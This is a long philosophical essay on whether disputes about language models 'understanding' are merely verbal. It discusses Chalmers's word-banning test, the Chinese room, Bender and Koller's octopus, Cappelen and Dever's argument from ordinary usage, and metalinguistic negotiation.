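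For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal, in a broad sense, if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. The parties don't need to be able to define the expression. In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus can agree about the animal and still differ over the word "fish", even if neither could define it. Chalmers's account can therefore apply to arguments about whether language models understand, though few of the people arguing could define "understand". A dispute can also be verbal when one party uses the word incorrectly. One of the people arguing about the squirrel, for example, may be mistaken about what English speakers mean by "go round".

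Therefore, nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether a dispute about it is verbal or factual. Two people may disagree about "Language models understand" because they use "understand" in different senses, while another two may use the word in the same sense and disagree about the facts.

### Banning the word

Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is wholly verbal. The two people stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about. This new disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the old one, roughly meaning that settling it either way would settle the original question for reasonable people. The original dispute was wholly verbal only if they can't find such a sentence, and even then there is an exception for a few very basic concepts.

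If two jurors disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer, they can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he held the knife. Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about without the word "planet", because they agree about Pluto's size and orbit. They might still disagree about what the president of an astronomical society has said about the word, but Chalmers excludes such disagreements because they affect the question about Pluto only through the meaning of "planet".

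A post on the forum LessWrong, *Whether LLMs "understand" anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, separates four things people might mean when they say a language model understands something. The table applies them to the model that planned a trip to Leeds for a ten o'clock meeting.

| What "understands" might mean | What it would mean for the timetable | The post author's verdict on models |
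|---|---|---|
| The weights encode a procedure that represents the topic. | The model contains a method for working back from an arrival time to a departure time. | Fairly obviously true, given examples from modular arithmetic, mazes and the board game Othello. |
| The weights encode a general reasoning ability that can handle many unrelated topics, including this one. | The same ability would cope with a seating plan or a tax form. | Not something to bet against. |
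| The model has that general ability and also distinguishes its picture of the world from the world. | It treats the timetable as a description that the real trains may not match. | Had not happened yet. |
| The model has that general ability and can also reason slowly and explicitly, as people do when quicker methods fail. | It can work through an awkward set of connections one step at a time. | Had not happened yet. |

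The two negative judgments are old. One reader replied that the distinction between picture and world comes in degrees and had already begun to appear. Many models also now write out long chains of thought.

Suppose Priya says the model understood her trip and Tom says it didn't. Priya means that the model contains a method for working out departure times. Tom means that it doesn't distinguish its timetable from the actual trains. If they state these claims without using the word "understood", each accepts the other's claim and the dispute ends. But Tom might instead think that the model copied the timetable from a similar one in its training data. He would then deny that it contains the method Priya describes, and they would still disagree without the word "understood". An experimenter could investigate that disagreement by changing the time of the meeting.

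The post's author admits to guessing what people mean without checking. The four senses therefore show how a dispute about understanding could be verbal, but they aren't evidence that most such disputes are.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, offers some evidence from public statements about intelligence. In their paper on GPT-4, Bubeck and colleagues emphasised the breadth of what the model could do. The computer scientist Yann LeCun emphasised current systems' weakness at reasoning and planning, and said they were not even as smart as a household cat. Nguyen suggests that such conflicts would be easier to sort out if we had a separate, numbered word for each aspect of intelligence, and argues that disputes about understanding also depend less on evidence than on what people assume understanding requires. The LeCun example only partly supports this. People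 can disagree about whether a system plans well without ever using the word "intelligent", so numbering the senses would leave that question open. Nguyen accepts that clearer terms alone can't settle whether a system understands.

### Two ways to predict a fall

All four senses in the LessWrong post concern what a model's weights encode, so they leave out people who judge understanding by what a system can do. *Machine understanding* (2026), by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from philosophy, psychology and computer science, covers more of the possibilities. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and points out that people who seem to disagree may have different systems or different targets in mind. One person may be talking about GPT-4 alone, and another about GPT-4 with a human supplying hints. Or one may be asking about understanding English grammar, and another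 about understanding the meanings of English words.

They then distinguish two main accounts of the relation. On a model-based account, understanding means having the right representations, algorithms or other internal properties. On an ability-based account, it means performing well across the right range of tasks, whatever is going on inside.

Either account can include further requirements, such as a particular causal history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex from long conversations with her, and that conversations with a different Alex would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If we say that it understands only the Alex it has met, we are counting its history as well as its present state. Either account could also require experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't experienced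 love, even if she knows what the word means.

Chen and colleagues compare the accounts by imagining two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than a table of real observations. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent.

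Dr Benchmark, an imaginary scientist, concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, because on an ability-based account understanding depends on the score on that test. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its internal structure explicitly represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP has only separate entries. On Dr Decode's model-based account, EQUATION would understand more even if the two systems had given identical answers.

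An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION. Suppose someone asks about a fall of 2.37 seconds and the table has no entry for that time. EQUATION gives about 27.5 metres, while LOOK-UP gives no answer. Researchers who test AI systems usually care about cases beyond those in the training data. If the relevant ability includes handling such cases, an ability-based account favours EQUATION, as Dr Decode's account does, but for a different reason.

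If understanding also requires a certain causal history, the answer depends on facts that the example leaves out. If someone filled LOOK-UP's table by timing real objects, the system is directly connected to those objects and to the air they fell through. Chen and colleagues think this connection might justify saying that LOOK-UP understands something narrow, such as how these objects fall in these conditions, but not that it understands gravity. They don't say where EQUATION came from, although its formula suggests that real measurements shaped it in some way. People who disagree about the two systems may be imagining different histories for them.

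Requiring experience doesn't readily settle the question, because nothing in the example suggests that either system has experience. Chen and colleagues see a partial parallel in John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. They suggest that one reason we may deny that this person understands is that following the book must feel so different from speaking Chinese.

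Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on both scores and on how both systems work. If they stop using the word "understanding", they have nothing left to disagree about, so their dispute is wholly verbal. But real researchers often leave it unclear whether they think a good score is understanding itself or only evidence of it. Someone who treats the 83 per cent as evidence that LOOK-UP will handle new times is making a factual mistake, which redefining "understanding" won't correct. So before deciding that two researchers are merely using a word differently, we have to ask how each expects the system to perform outside the test. Chen and colleagues include the distinction between evidence of understanding and understanding itself in a five-step procedure for evaluating such claims.

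They also explain why a verbal dispute like this can have consequences. Four scientists assessing whether an AI system understands anxiety might each rely on different evidence: its internal representations, its test results, its training and past interactions, or whether it feels anxious. Unless they say which account of understanding they are assuming, they will talk past one another, and a decision about letting the system prescribe drugs could depend on whose evidence is accepted.

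### Whether the senses are really separate

Three of the four senses of "understand" in the LessWrong post share the same general reasoning ability, and two of those three only add something to it. The senses are therefore more closely related than those of "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place that lends money, where knowing about one doesn't help with the other.

Model-based and ability-based accounts are also hard to keep apart. Chen and colleagues note that we would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if she regularly misapplied it, even if neuroscientists found that her brain encoded it. A model-based account therefore seems to need to refer to what the internal structure enables a system to do. Someone who judges understanding by abilities has to infer a general ability from a finite set of answers, and looking inside the system can help.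 A tester also has to decide which changes to a problem should not affect the answer, which may involve assumptions about how a system ought to represent the problem. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two accounts converge in practice.

In people, the different things that "understand" can refer to usually occur together. A law student who does well in the bar exam normally has relevant knowledge, some experience and an ability to handle unfamiliar cases, so we rarely need to say which of these we mean by "understands the law". GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent on that exam without any experience of legal practice, and perhaps without the ability to generalise that the exam is meant to measure. This may be why people disagree so much more about whether language models understand than about whether law students do.

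Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, argues that we shouldn't expect a fixed list of senses. He thinks a concept can travel from one practice to another, remaining recognisably the same but taking on slightly different features in each. We ask for an explanation of why a friend is angry, of why an experiment gave the result it did, and of a step in a calculus lesson. All three are equally genuine uses of the concept of explanation.

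"Understand" also varies with context, because understanding comes in degrees and is judged by comparison. Someone may understand calculus well for a high school pupil but badly for a professor, and a civil engineer may need a different kind of understanding from either. Stokhof also thinks that we judge understanding by a web of connected abilities, including responding, deciding and caring. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and should stay in bed, because it responds to the time but can't adapt its response to the wider situation.

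Many of these abilities involve doing things as well as saying them. If someone can pick Pythagoras's theorem out of a list but can't use it in a calculation, we don't say she understands it. Stokhof concludes that a chatbot which only exchanges text doesn't understand language in the way people do, and that calling what it does "understanding language" means "forking the concept". He doesn't think giving a system a body or a wider range of actions would necessarily undo this split. A system that books a table without picking up a phone has arguably done the same thing as a person who rings the restaurant, but it is less clear that sending a message to a grieving friend is the same thing as silently embracing her.

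Part of this fits Chalmers's account well. If one person calls Michael Jordan tall for an academic and another denies that he is tall for a basketball player, Chalmers counts their dispute as verbal. He could say the same if two people disagree over whether a model understands calculus because one compares it with school pupils and the other with professors. But if they agree to ask whether it understands calculus well enough to check the design of a bridge, they can drop "understand" and ask whether an engineer should rely on its checks. People who have seen the same test results may still disagree about that because they differ over how much risk is acceptable.

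### Leighton on meaning

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, the philosopher Tanner Leighton asks whether language models take part in language, a slightly different question from whether they understand. Leighton thinks the answer depends on the theory of meaning one starts from, but refuses to dismiss the debate as merely verbal.

On Paul Grice's theory, a speaker means something by her words only if she intends her audience to respond in a certain way, partly because they recognise that intention. According to Leighton, language models have no such intentions, so on Grice's theory they don't count as speakers. Other theories require a causal connection between words and things. A model has never seen a train, but people who had seen trains wrote the texts it trained on, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Leighton recommends starting with what supporters of all these theories can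 accept, which is that people draw conclusions from a model's sentences, challenge them and get corrections. Leighton would add further requirements only when a particular purpose calls for them.

Leighton divides the question of whether a model's sentences have meaning into whether they have a role in reasoning and whether they are about things in the world. Take the sentence "The 7.30 reaches Leeds at 9.30." Leighton thinks it clearly has a role in reasoning, since it implies that the train doesn't arrive at eleven. Whether it is about the actual train is more controversial. Leighton says it is if people are entitled to treat it that way, and that they are entitled if anyone can challenge the sentence, errors require its withdrawal, and observations such as an empty platform count against it. A follower of Grice would say that this entitlement also requires a speaker with the right intentions.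 The two can stop using the word "meaning" and still disagree about what entitles people to treat the sentence as a claim about the train.

The next step in Chalmers's method would be to ban "entitled". If the two philosophers agree about when travellers should rely on the sentence and who is to blame if it's wrong, it is hard to see what they still disagree about. If they don't, they disagree about how people should act, and Leighton is right that the debate isn't merely verbal. There may also be more factual disagreement than Leighton allows. Leighton says most parties agree that language models have no mental states, but Cappelen and Dever regard ChatGPT as a complete thinking agent.

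### Disagreements that survive the ban

Bender and Bubeck would probably still disagree if they both stopped using the word "understand". Bender could say that no system trained only on text can learn to recover what a writer intended, and a supporter of Bubeck could reply that models do this whenever they correctly answer a badly worded question. Their dispute would then be at most partly verbal. But they might also disagree over the word "recover", because Bender holds that the reader, not the chatbot, makes sense of the text, so they would have to stop using that word too.

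It isn't obvious where this process should stop. One of the senses in the LessWrong post relies on "general reasoning ability", and people disagree about whether models reason. Someone might explain understanding in terms of reasoning, reasoning in terms of grasping what follows from what, and grasping in terms of understanding. Chalmers thinks some concepts are more basic than others and that the process ends with those. He admits he has no conclusive argument against the view that there is only a web of connected words with no privileged place to stop.

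The exception for basic concepts matters most if someone thinks that understanding requires experience. Two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious can replace "conscious" with "have experiences" or "there is something it is like to be a mouse", but this hardly helps. When they run out of such phrases, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks this is because they have reached a bedrock concept, one too basic to explain in other terms, and not because their dispute was verbal. A dispute about whether language models have experiences could be like this. Dennett would disagree, since he held that no real question about consciousness remains once we know what a system can discriminate, report and so on. But if two people agree that a model has no experiences and differ only over whether understanding requires them, their dispute is about the word "understand".

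A critic might claim that understanding is bedrock too, so that even if we agreed on a model's performance, structure, history and experience, it would be a further question whether the model *really* understands. Chalmers thinks people can rarely justify this move. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle and disagree only about whether it is a car, we don't suppose that one of them has missed a deep fact about it. He accepts that a question of usage can matter in practice. If someone offers a prize for a man who goes round a squirrel, the judges have to decide what "goes round" means. But they need only study the meaning of the words, which wouldn't be enough to find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth.

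### The pluralists' reply

Chalmers is a pluralist about most philosophical terms. He thinks that several interesting properties are usually associated with a word such as "free" or "belief", and that it matters little which of them we use the word for. Chen and colleagues don't commit to one account of understanding either, and they designed their framework so that a pluralist could use it.

Pluralists can accept that the senses of "understand" are connected. A loaf's weight is connected with its size, but a recipe writer still has to specify which is meant, because some loaves are denser than others. Similarly, LOOK-UP scores higher than EQUATION on one test but has less of the relevant internal structure, so a higher score doesn't always go with more structure. Pluralists can also say that any question that survives the ban is better than the original. An experimenter knows what to look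 for when asked "Does the model contain a method for working out departure times?" but not when asked "Does it understand?"

Proponents of this view can also explain how to choose between the senses. Chalmers recommends asking what we want a property for and then finding out what can serve that purpose. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ability-based account may serve us best if we want a reliable tool. If we are studying a chess program to learn why its strategies work, we have more reason to care about its internal structure. With a therapist or companion, causal history and experience may matter more. Some philosophers add that it can matter which property we call "understanding", and they treat arguments about this as negotiations over how people should use the word.

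Pluralism becomes too permissive, though, if people can answer every objection by adding another numbered sense of "understand". A developer whose system fails on unfamiliar problems could always say that it understands in a sense that doesn't require solving them. Chalmers's advice limits this, because a new sense is worth having only if the property it picks out explains something or helps someone decide what to do.

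Chalmers also allows for exceptions to pluralism. One property might do everything we want from understanding better than any other, and we would then have good reason to say that people had been arguing about that property all along. The falling-objects example leaves this possibility open. EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP both on internal structure and on times that aren't in the table, and it succeeds on those times because of its structure.

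## The view that everyone is disputing one question

Chalmers allows that people who argue about whether language models understand may all be arguing about the same property. Many of those most committed to an answer assume that they are. Both sides claim to use "understand" in its ordinary, literal sense, in which a ticket clerk understands a question about trains. If both do, one side is wrong about the models, and distinguishing senses of the word won't resolve the disagreement.

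Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, made the assumption explicit. Critics had told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether something understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He agreed, but said this made no difference because some cases are clear. He understood stories in English, followed them less well in French and German, and couldn't follow them at all in Chinese. His car and his adding machine understood nothing. People do say that an automatic door knows when to open, but Searle called this a metaphor that we find natural because our tools serve our purposes. If computers understood stories only in the way a door understands instructions from its photoelectric cell, he wrote, the issue would not be worth discussing. He was arguing against the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who claimed that computers have exactly the kind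 of cognition that people have.

Cappelen and Dever give the opposite answer but reject the metaphorical reading just as firmly. They hold that users who say ChatGPT understood a question mean it literally and are right. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the current debate as being about what models genuinely understand and what they only appear to understand. That contrast requires a shared standard of genuine understanding, just as saying that a stone only looks like a diamond requires some idea of what a real diamond is.

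### Starting from what users see

Cappelen and Dever begin with simple observations. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". If we tell it that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, it accepts the correction.

They then link mental capacities to one another. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about that topic, and so has beliefs about it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions and goals, and something that chooses actions to reach its goals can reason. This takes them from "it understood my question" to a complete thinking agent. They don't claim that the links are necessary, but correct answers are good evidence of knowledge, which is why teachers set exams.

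Cappelen and Dever offer a supporting argument for readers who doubt the observations. They argue that people are excellent at telling things with minds from things without them. Hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has a mind, and if pressed, they would put the success rate well above 99 per cent. Huge numbers of people have talked to chatbots at length and judged that they say and believe things. Cappelen and Dever take this as strong evidence that chatbots do, which we should accept unless we find evidence against it. An obvious worry is that people were also fooled by ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules. They reply that it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences and asked to talk in person.

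The weak point is that this success rate comes from judging neighbours, dogs and refrigerators. Someone who never mistakes a stone for a duck may still be fooled by a decoy, because its maker copied the features by which people recognise ducks. Language models are trained to produce human-like text, and fluent conversation is one of the main signs by which people recognise a mind. Cappelen and Dever answer that we need not worry about decoys unless we already have some reason to think that Claude lacks a mind. But a buyer can reasonably doubt an art expert who has never dealt with forgers, even if the buyer has no particular reason to think the painting is a forgery.

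Their remarks on definitions bear more directly on whether the two sides share a question. They separate "Do language models understand questions?" from "What does it take to understand a question?" and think we can answer the first without answering the second. People could find frogs long before anyone knew about genes, and biologists still disagree about whether genes, ancestry or interbreeding makes something a frog. We can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by asking some Mandarin speakers to talk to her, even though linguists haven't agreed on the grammar of any language. If this is right, Dr Benchmark, who judges understanding by test scores, and Dr Decode, who judges it by internal structure, may be using the word in the same sense. They may have rival theories of what understanding is, as the biologists do about frogs.

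### Loose talk and pretence

Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on users meaning what they say literally. They cite an analysis of more than 600,000 research papers in which human-like descriptions of technology became steadily more common, but word counts can't show whether the writers meant those descriptions literally. The writers might have been speaking loosely, like a cook who says dinner will be ready in an hour and serves it after 55 minutes. The table applies three linguistic tests for loose speech.

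| Test | Loose or figurative talk | Talk about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction: ask whether the speaker really means it. | Someone who says "My refrigerator is angry at me" will admit that it can't get angry and that the ice machine is faulty. | Someone who says "ChatGPT told me how to get from Heathrow to central London" will insist that it did, and describe the directions. |
| Qualifiers: add "roughly" or "exactly". | "Dinner will be ready in roughly an hour" says how loosely to take the time. | "Claude roughly answered my question" says that the answer was a little off the point, not that Claude did something similar to answering. |
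| Conjunction: use one verb for a person and a chatbot. | "My uncle and the stock market are both depressed" sounds like a joke. | "Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question" sounds normal. |

They add that people who speak loosely can normally say something more precise instead. The cook can say "55 minutes", but users have no exact statement that "it answered me" roughly stands in for. It is also unclear what would count as close to answering. Replying "Why do you want to know?" is at least a deliberate response to a question, yet nobody would call it an answer, even loosely.

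The retraction test is the most persuasive of the three, although Cappelen and Dever made up the conversations. Asking real users would be better. If a user were asked whether the chatbot *really* understood her, she might say, "Well, it gave me the right trains," which is closer to a retreat.

The qualifier test shows less, because a sentence that can't take "roughly" may still be figurative. "My refrigerator is angry" is certainly figurative, yet "My refrigerator is roughly angry" sounds wrong. "Strictly speaking" would be a more useful qualifier because it isn't limited to quantities. Users would probably disagree about whether to accept "Strictly speaking, it didn't understand me."

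A different problem with the conjunction test is that it uses the verb "answer". "My aunt and the encyclopedia both answered my question" sounds normal too, but nobody concludes that the encyclopedia understood the question. "Simon and ChatGPT both understood our question" would be a better example, and it also sounds normal. This is some evidence against "understood" having two unrelated senses, but it doesn't rule out two related ones. "My aunt and her diet are both healthy" doesn't sound like a joke, although a diet is healthy only in the sense that it keeps people well.

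Another suggestion is that users are pretending. Children at a make-believe tea party use leaves as cups, and if the wind blows a leaf away, then in the game a guest has lost her cup. On this view, a chatbot's text is a prop like the leaf. When "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appears on the screen, users pretend that someone has told them so. Cappelen and Dever object that pretending takes effort and that people eventually stop. Children can also change the rules and decide that a broom is now a dragon instead of a horse, whereas no user decides that the sentence about Madrid will count as a question about Hitchcock films.

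People who follow fixed rules can still be engaging in make-believe. Chess players have said for centuries that a bishop attacks a queen, and the rules determine when that is true, but the players don't believe that a piece of wood is hostile. They differ from chatbot users in that they will admit this as soon as anyone asks. The case against pretence, like the case against loose talk, therefore depends on what users say when challenged.

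If users do stand by their words, they mean roughly the same thing by "understood" when they say it of an AI system as when they say it of a person. For everyone to be disputing one question, critics must also mean the same thing, but the tests don't cover what critics mean when they deny that a system understood. Critics could be denying something more demanding than what users affirm.

### A more cautious yes

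In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a modest form of what they call "inflationism", the view that at least some mental attributions to language models are warranted. Like Cappelen and Dever, they start from people's readiness to treat chatbots as having minds. If we had exchanged letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime without meeting, they argue, we would naturally infer that the pen-pal had a mind. It would be arbitrary to withdraw that inference merely on learning that the pen-pal was a machine, though further evidence can defeat it. They examine two kinds of evidence that critics offer, failures on altered tasks and facts about how the models work or came about, and conclude that neither rules out every mental attribution.

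On this view, everyday practice is also evidence about what mental words mean, as it is for the word "plant". Biologists have corrected ordinary usage by excluding kelp, but the word still fits the natural group of all green plants better than a narrower group that leaves out much of what people call plants. Similarly, if people readily say that chatbots believe things, this counts in favour of accounts of belief broad enough to include chatbots. A scientist who prefers a narrower account has to explain why so many people are wrong.

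On Fodor's account, a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the causal role we expect of beliefs. A language model would believe that the meeting in Leeds starts at ten if one of its states carried that information and helped to bring about the choice of train in the way a belief would. Grzankowski and his coauthors make the modest claim that belief, desire and knowledge are undemanding enough for a language model to have. They are much more cautious about consciousness, rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency. "It knew the train times" would therefore be easier to justify than "it deliberated about which train to recommend". They don't place understanding in either group.

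They also face a difficulty about meaning. Human belief may involve more than Fodor's account includes. In that case, they say, a model that satisfies the account would have "F-beliefs", which are simpler than human beliefs but still genuinely mental. A critic could accept this and still deny that models have beliefs. The two sides would then agree about the models and disagree about what "belief" means. Modest inflationism therefore fits less well than Cappelen and Dever's view with the idea that everyone is disputing one question.

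### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people would say no if asked whether he ate it, even though that isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could also give such answers because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

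Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to which others, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he sends back the answers. His argument runs as follows:

1. By following rules of this kind, Searle could carry out any program that a computer can, and his answers could be as good as a native speaker's.
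2. He still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the same program has nothing, as far as the program goes, that he lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

The conclusion applies to every program, including language models, however good its answers. In principle, a person could do a model's arithmetic by hand. For a model with 100 billion weights, each token takes about 200 billion multiplications and additions. At one a second, a single token would take more than six thousand years. Someone may reasonably wonder how far to trust an impression of what such a process would understand.

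According to the "systems reply", Searle in the room is only part of a larger system that includes the rules and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), calls the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. McCarthy agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but thinks that Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding hold. Searle argues that any such subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another, and that supporters of the reply assume what they need to prove.

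The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a case that counts against Searle's step from the man to the system. Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. Someone in a room who had never heard of chess could follow the instructions, and people outside would see good moves. It seems natural to say that something in the room is playing chess, though the person doesn't know it. The case shows that we can't infer what a system does from what its operator knows, though it doesn't prove that something in Searle's room understands Chinese.

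Cappelen and Dever reply that their argument rests on evidence, which can be strong without being conclusive. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we suspect him, even though an innocent man could be in the same position. Similarly, fluent answers are still evidence of understanding even if they can be produced without it. To cancel that evidence, a critic would have to identify what the room lacks and show that language models lack it too. Searle says the room lacks the causal powers by which brains produce understanding, but he doesn't say which powers those are, so nobody can check a model for them.

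By 2010 Searle was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that his original argument doesn't directly support this change, and that someone could hold that a program understands without being conscious. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book. If Searle thinks that understanding depends on consciousness, he still contradicts them. But if by "understand" he means "consciously understand", they could accept his conclusion without giving up their own.

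### The octopus

Bender and Koller's octopus learns to imitate one of two English speakers by noticing statistical patterns in their messages, such as which words occur in similar contexts. Since it has never seen any of the things they mention, it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of language and something outside language.
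2. A system that trains only on text receives the form of language and nothing else.
3. Nothing can learn how two things are related from examples of just one of them.
4. So a system that trains only on text can't learn meaning.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad had earlier compared this predicament to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe several replies, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out the difficulties some of these replies face.

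One reply is that words can refer to things their user has never encountered. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy because their community has a history of using the name. Cappelen and Dever cite Saul Kripke's point that someone with entirely wrong ideas about the logician Gödel can still use his name to refer to him. They call it an "insane standard" to require speakers to pick out what their words refer to. A model might inherit reference from the people whose texts it trained on. But Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use a name as others do, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Some philosophers think a model's design can take the place of this intention, and others drop the requirement. Inheritance also doesn't explain how a model could name something new, such as part of a picture it has just made out of keyboard characters.

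Other philosophers doubt that meaning always depends on a relation to things in the world. The meaning of "justice" or "prime number" may consist largely in how the concept connects with other concepts, and text is full of evidence about those connections. But Ned Block's version of this theory included connections with perception and action, which a system that only handles text doesn't have in any straightforward way. Also, if every meaning depends on the whole network of connections, learning one new fact could change them all.

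Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, thinks that experiments should decide whether models have the kind of structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. She and Roma Patel gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "north" and "left", in a small text grid. It could then use other direction words, even when they rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. So the relations it had learned between the words matched the relations between real directions. A supporter of Bender and Koller could reply that a street plan without names may fit two towns equally well, so a plan can match a town's layout without being about that town in particular.

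Many newer systems don't fit the second premise. They take in images and sound, and some act through software. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of "delete". Most of this feedback still reaches the model as text, and it changes the weights only if developers use it in further training. Someone could accept Bender and Koller's argument about text-only systems but think it doesn't apply to these newer ones. Searle's argument would still apply, because to the man in the room a camera's signals would be more symbols to look up.

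Cappelen and Dever also think that billions of conversations with ChatGPT outweigh a few people's reactions to a strange story. But if all those users rely on the same cue, having more of them adds little evidence. Billions of people have watched the sun cross the sky, but this doesn't give us billions of independent reasons to think that it goes round the Earth.

### Whether researchers mean it literally

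In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that psychological words usually keep their literal meaning in science. When biologists write that fruit flies decide, or that neurons prefer one stimulus to another, she thinks they mean the same capacities that people have. She rejects three other views: that such sentences are nonsense, as Bennett and Hacker would say, that they are metaphors, and that the words have taken on thinner, technical meanings. If AI researchers had given "understand" a technical meaning, as physicists did with "work", they and their critics might be talking about different things.

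An important part of Figdor's case is that scientists extend the same mathematical models from people to other creatures. In a drift-diffusion model of a choice between two options, evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the chooser then acts. In each short interval d*t*, the evidence changes by *v* d*t* plus random noise, where *v* is the average rate at which evidence favours one option. When the options are hard to tell apart, *v* is small, so choices take longer and errors are more common. Psychologists used the model for people's decisions, and biologists found that it also fitted flies choosing between two strengths of the same smell. Figdor takes this as a reason to think that "decide" refers to the same thing in people and flies.

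Her examples are living things and their parts. Extending her argument to language models would require a similar model of understanding that fits both people and machines, and psychologists have no agreed equation for understanding. Some psychological words in AI have also clearly become technical. Researchers who report that a network has "attention" mean that it performs a certain operation, not that it is alert. As Millière and Buckner explain, this operation updates each token's numbers with a weighted combination of information from other tokens.

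Grzankowski and colleagues sensibly suggest reading scientists' mental language literally by default unless another reading is more plausible. The formula for "attention" provides a more plausible reading. "Understands" has no such formula, so the default is to read it literally. But researchers may still mean different things by it. Millière and Buckner warn that authors in different disciplines use "understanding" differently and risk talking past one another.

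### One meaning, but perhaps no settled answer

People can share a question while holding very different theories of the subject. Doctors once blamed malaria on bad air and now blame a parasite. If an eighteenth-century doctor and a modern one disagreed about whether a feverish child had malaria, they would be disagreeing about the child, and a blood test could show who was right. Searle and his opponents may be in the same position. Both sides start from ordinary cases in which a person understands a conversation, and they disagree about whether a machine is doing the same thing.

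The two sides also still disagree if they stop using the word "understand". Bender and Koller's argument implies that a text-only chatbot that produces "Paris is the capital of France" hasn't learned what "Paris" refers to. Cappelen and Dever say that the chatbot has told us something about Paris. The two sides might mean different things by "refer", but their disagreement is at least more specific. Van Duijn and colleagues think the philosophical dispute is partly about words, while the strength of the structure that models learn is a question for experiments.

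The comparison with malaria works because a parasite causes the cases that doctors had been grouping together. Nobody has found a single thing that underlies all cases of understanding in people. Knowledge, skill and experience usually occur together in people, so speakers could share a meaning of "understand" that doesn't settle whether the word applies to a language model.

Cappelen and Dever compare understanding to walking. We can see that some robots walk, so we learn that walking doesn't require muscles. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared the question of whether machines can think to the question of whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and no discovery about submarines would show that this usage is wrong. We can't use the tests for loose talk and pretence to decide which comparison is better, because they show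 at most that users sincerely apply "understand" to chatbots, and people could sincerely start saying that submarines swim.

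## The view that the dispute is about how the words should be used

English speakers could argue about whether to start saying that submarines swim, and one side might have better reasons, even though no discovery about submarines would show that they do. Dairy farmers and oat drink manufacturers argue openly about whether oat drinks should be called "milk". Some philosophers think that people often argue about how to use a word without saying so. If so, two people could agree about everything a language model does, mean different things by "understand", and still disagree about something important, namely how the word should be used.

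### How people who mean different things can disagree

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) imagine two cooks who have just tasted the same chilli. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes. To put numbers on the example, suppose both rate its heat five out of ten, but Oscar calls anything above four spicy and Callie calls nothing below seven spicy. Then both have said something true.

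They still disagree, because each is also recommending a threshold for "spicy". Oscar conveys that they should use the word for this chilli, and Callie conveys that they shouldn't. The choice matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy.

Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers use a word in conflicting ways to put forward views about how people should use it. Oscar and Callie have no existing standard to look up, but other disputes about words are factual. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in a country, two locals may give different answers, and one of them may be wrong about local usage.

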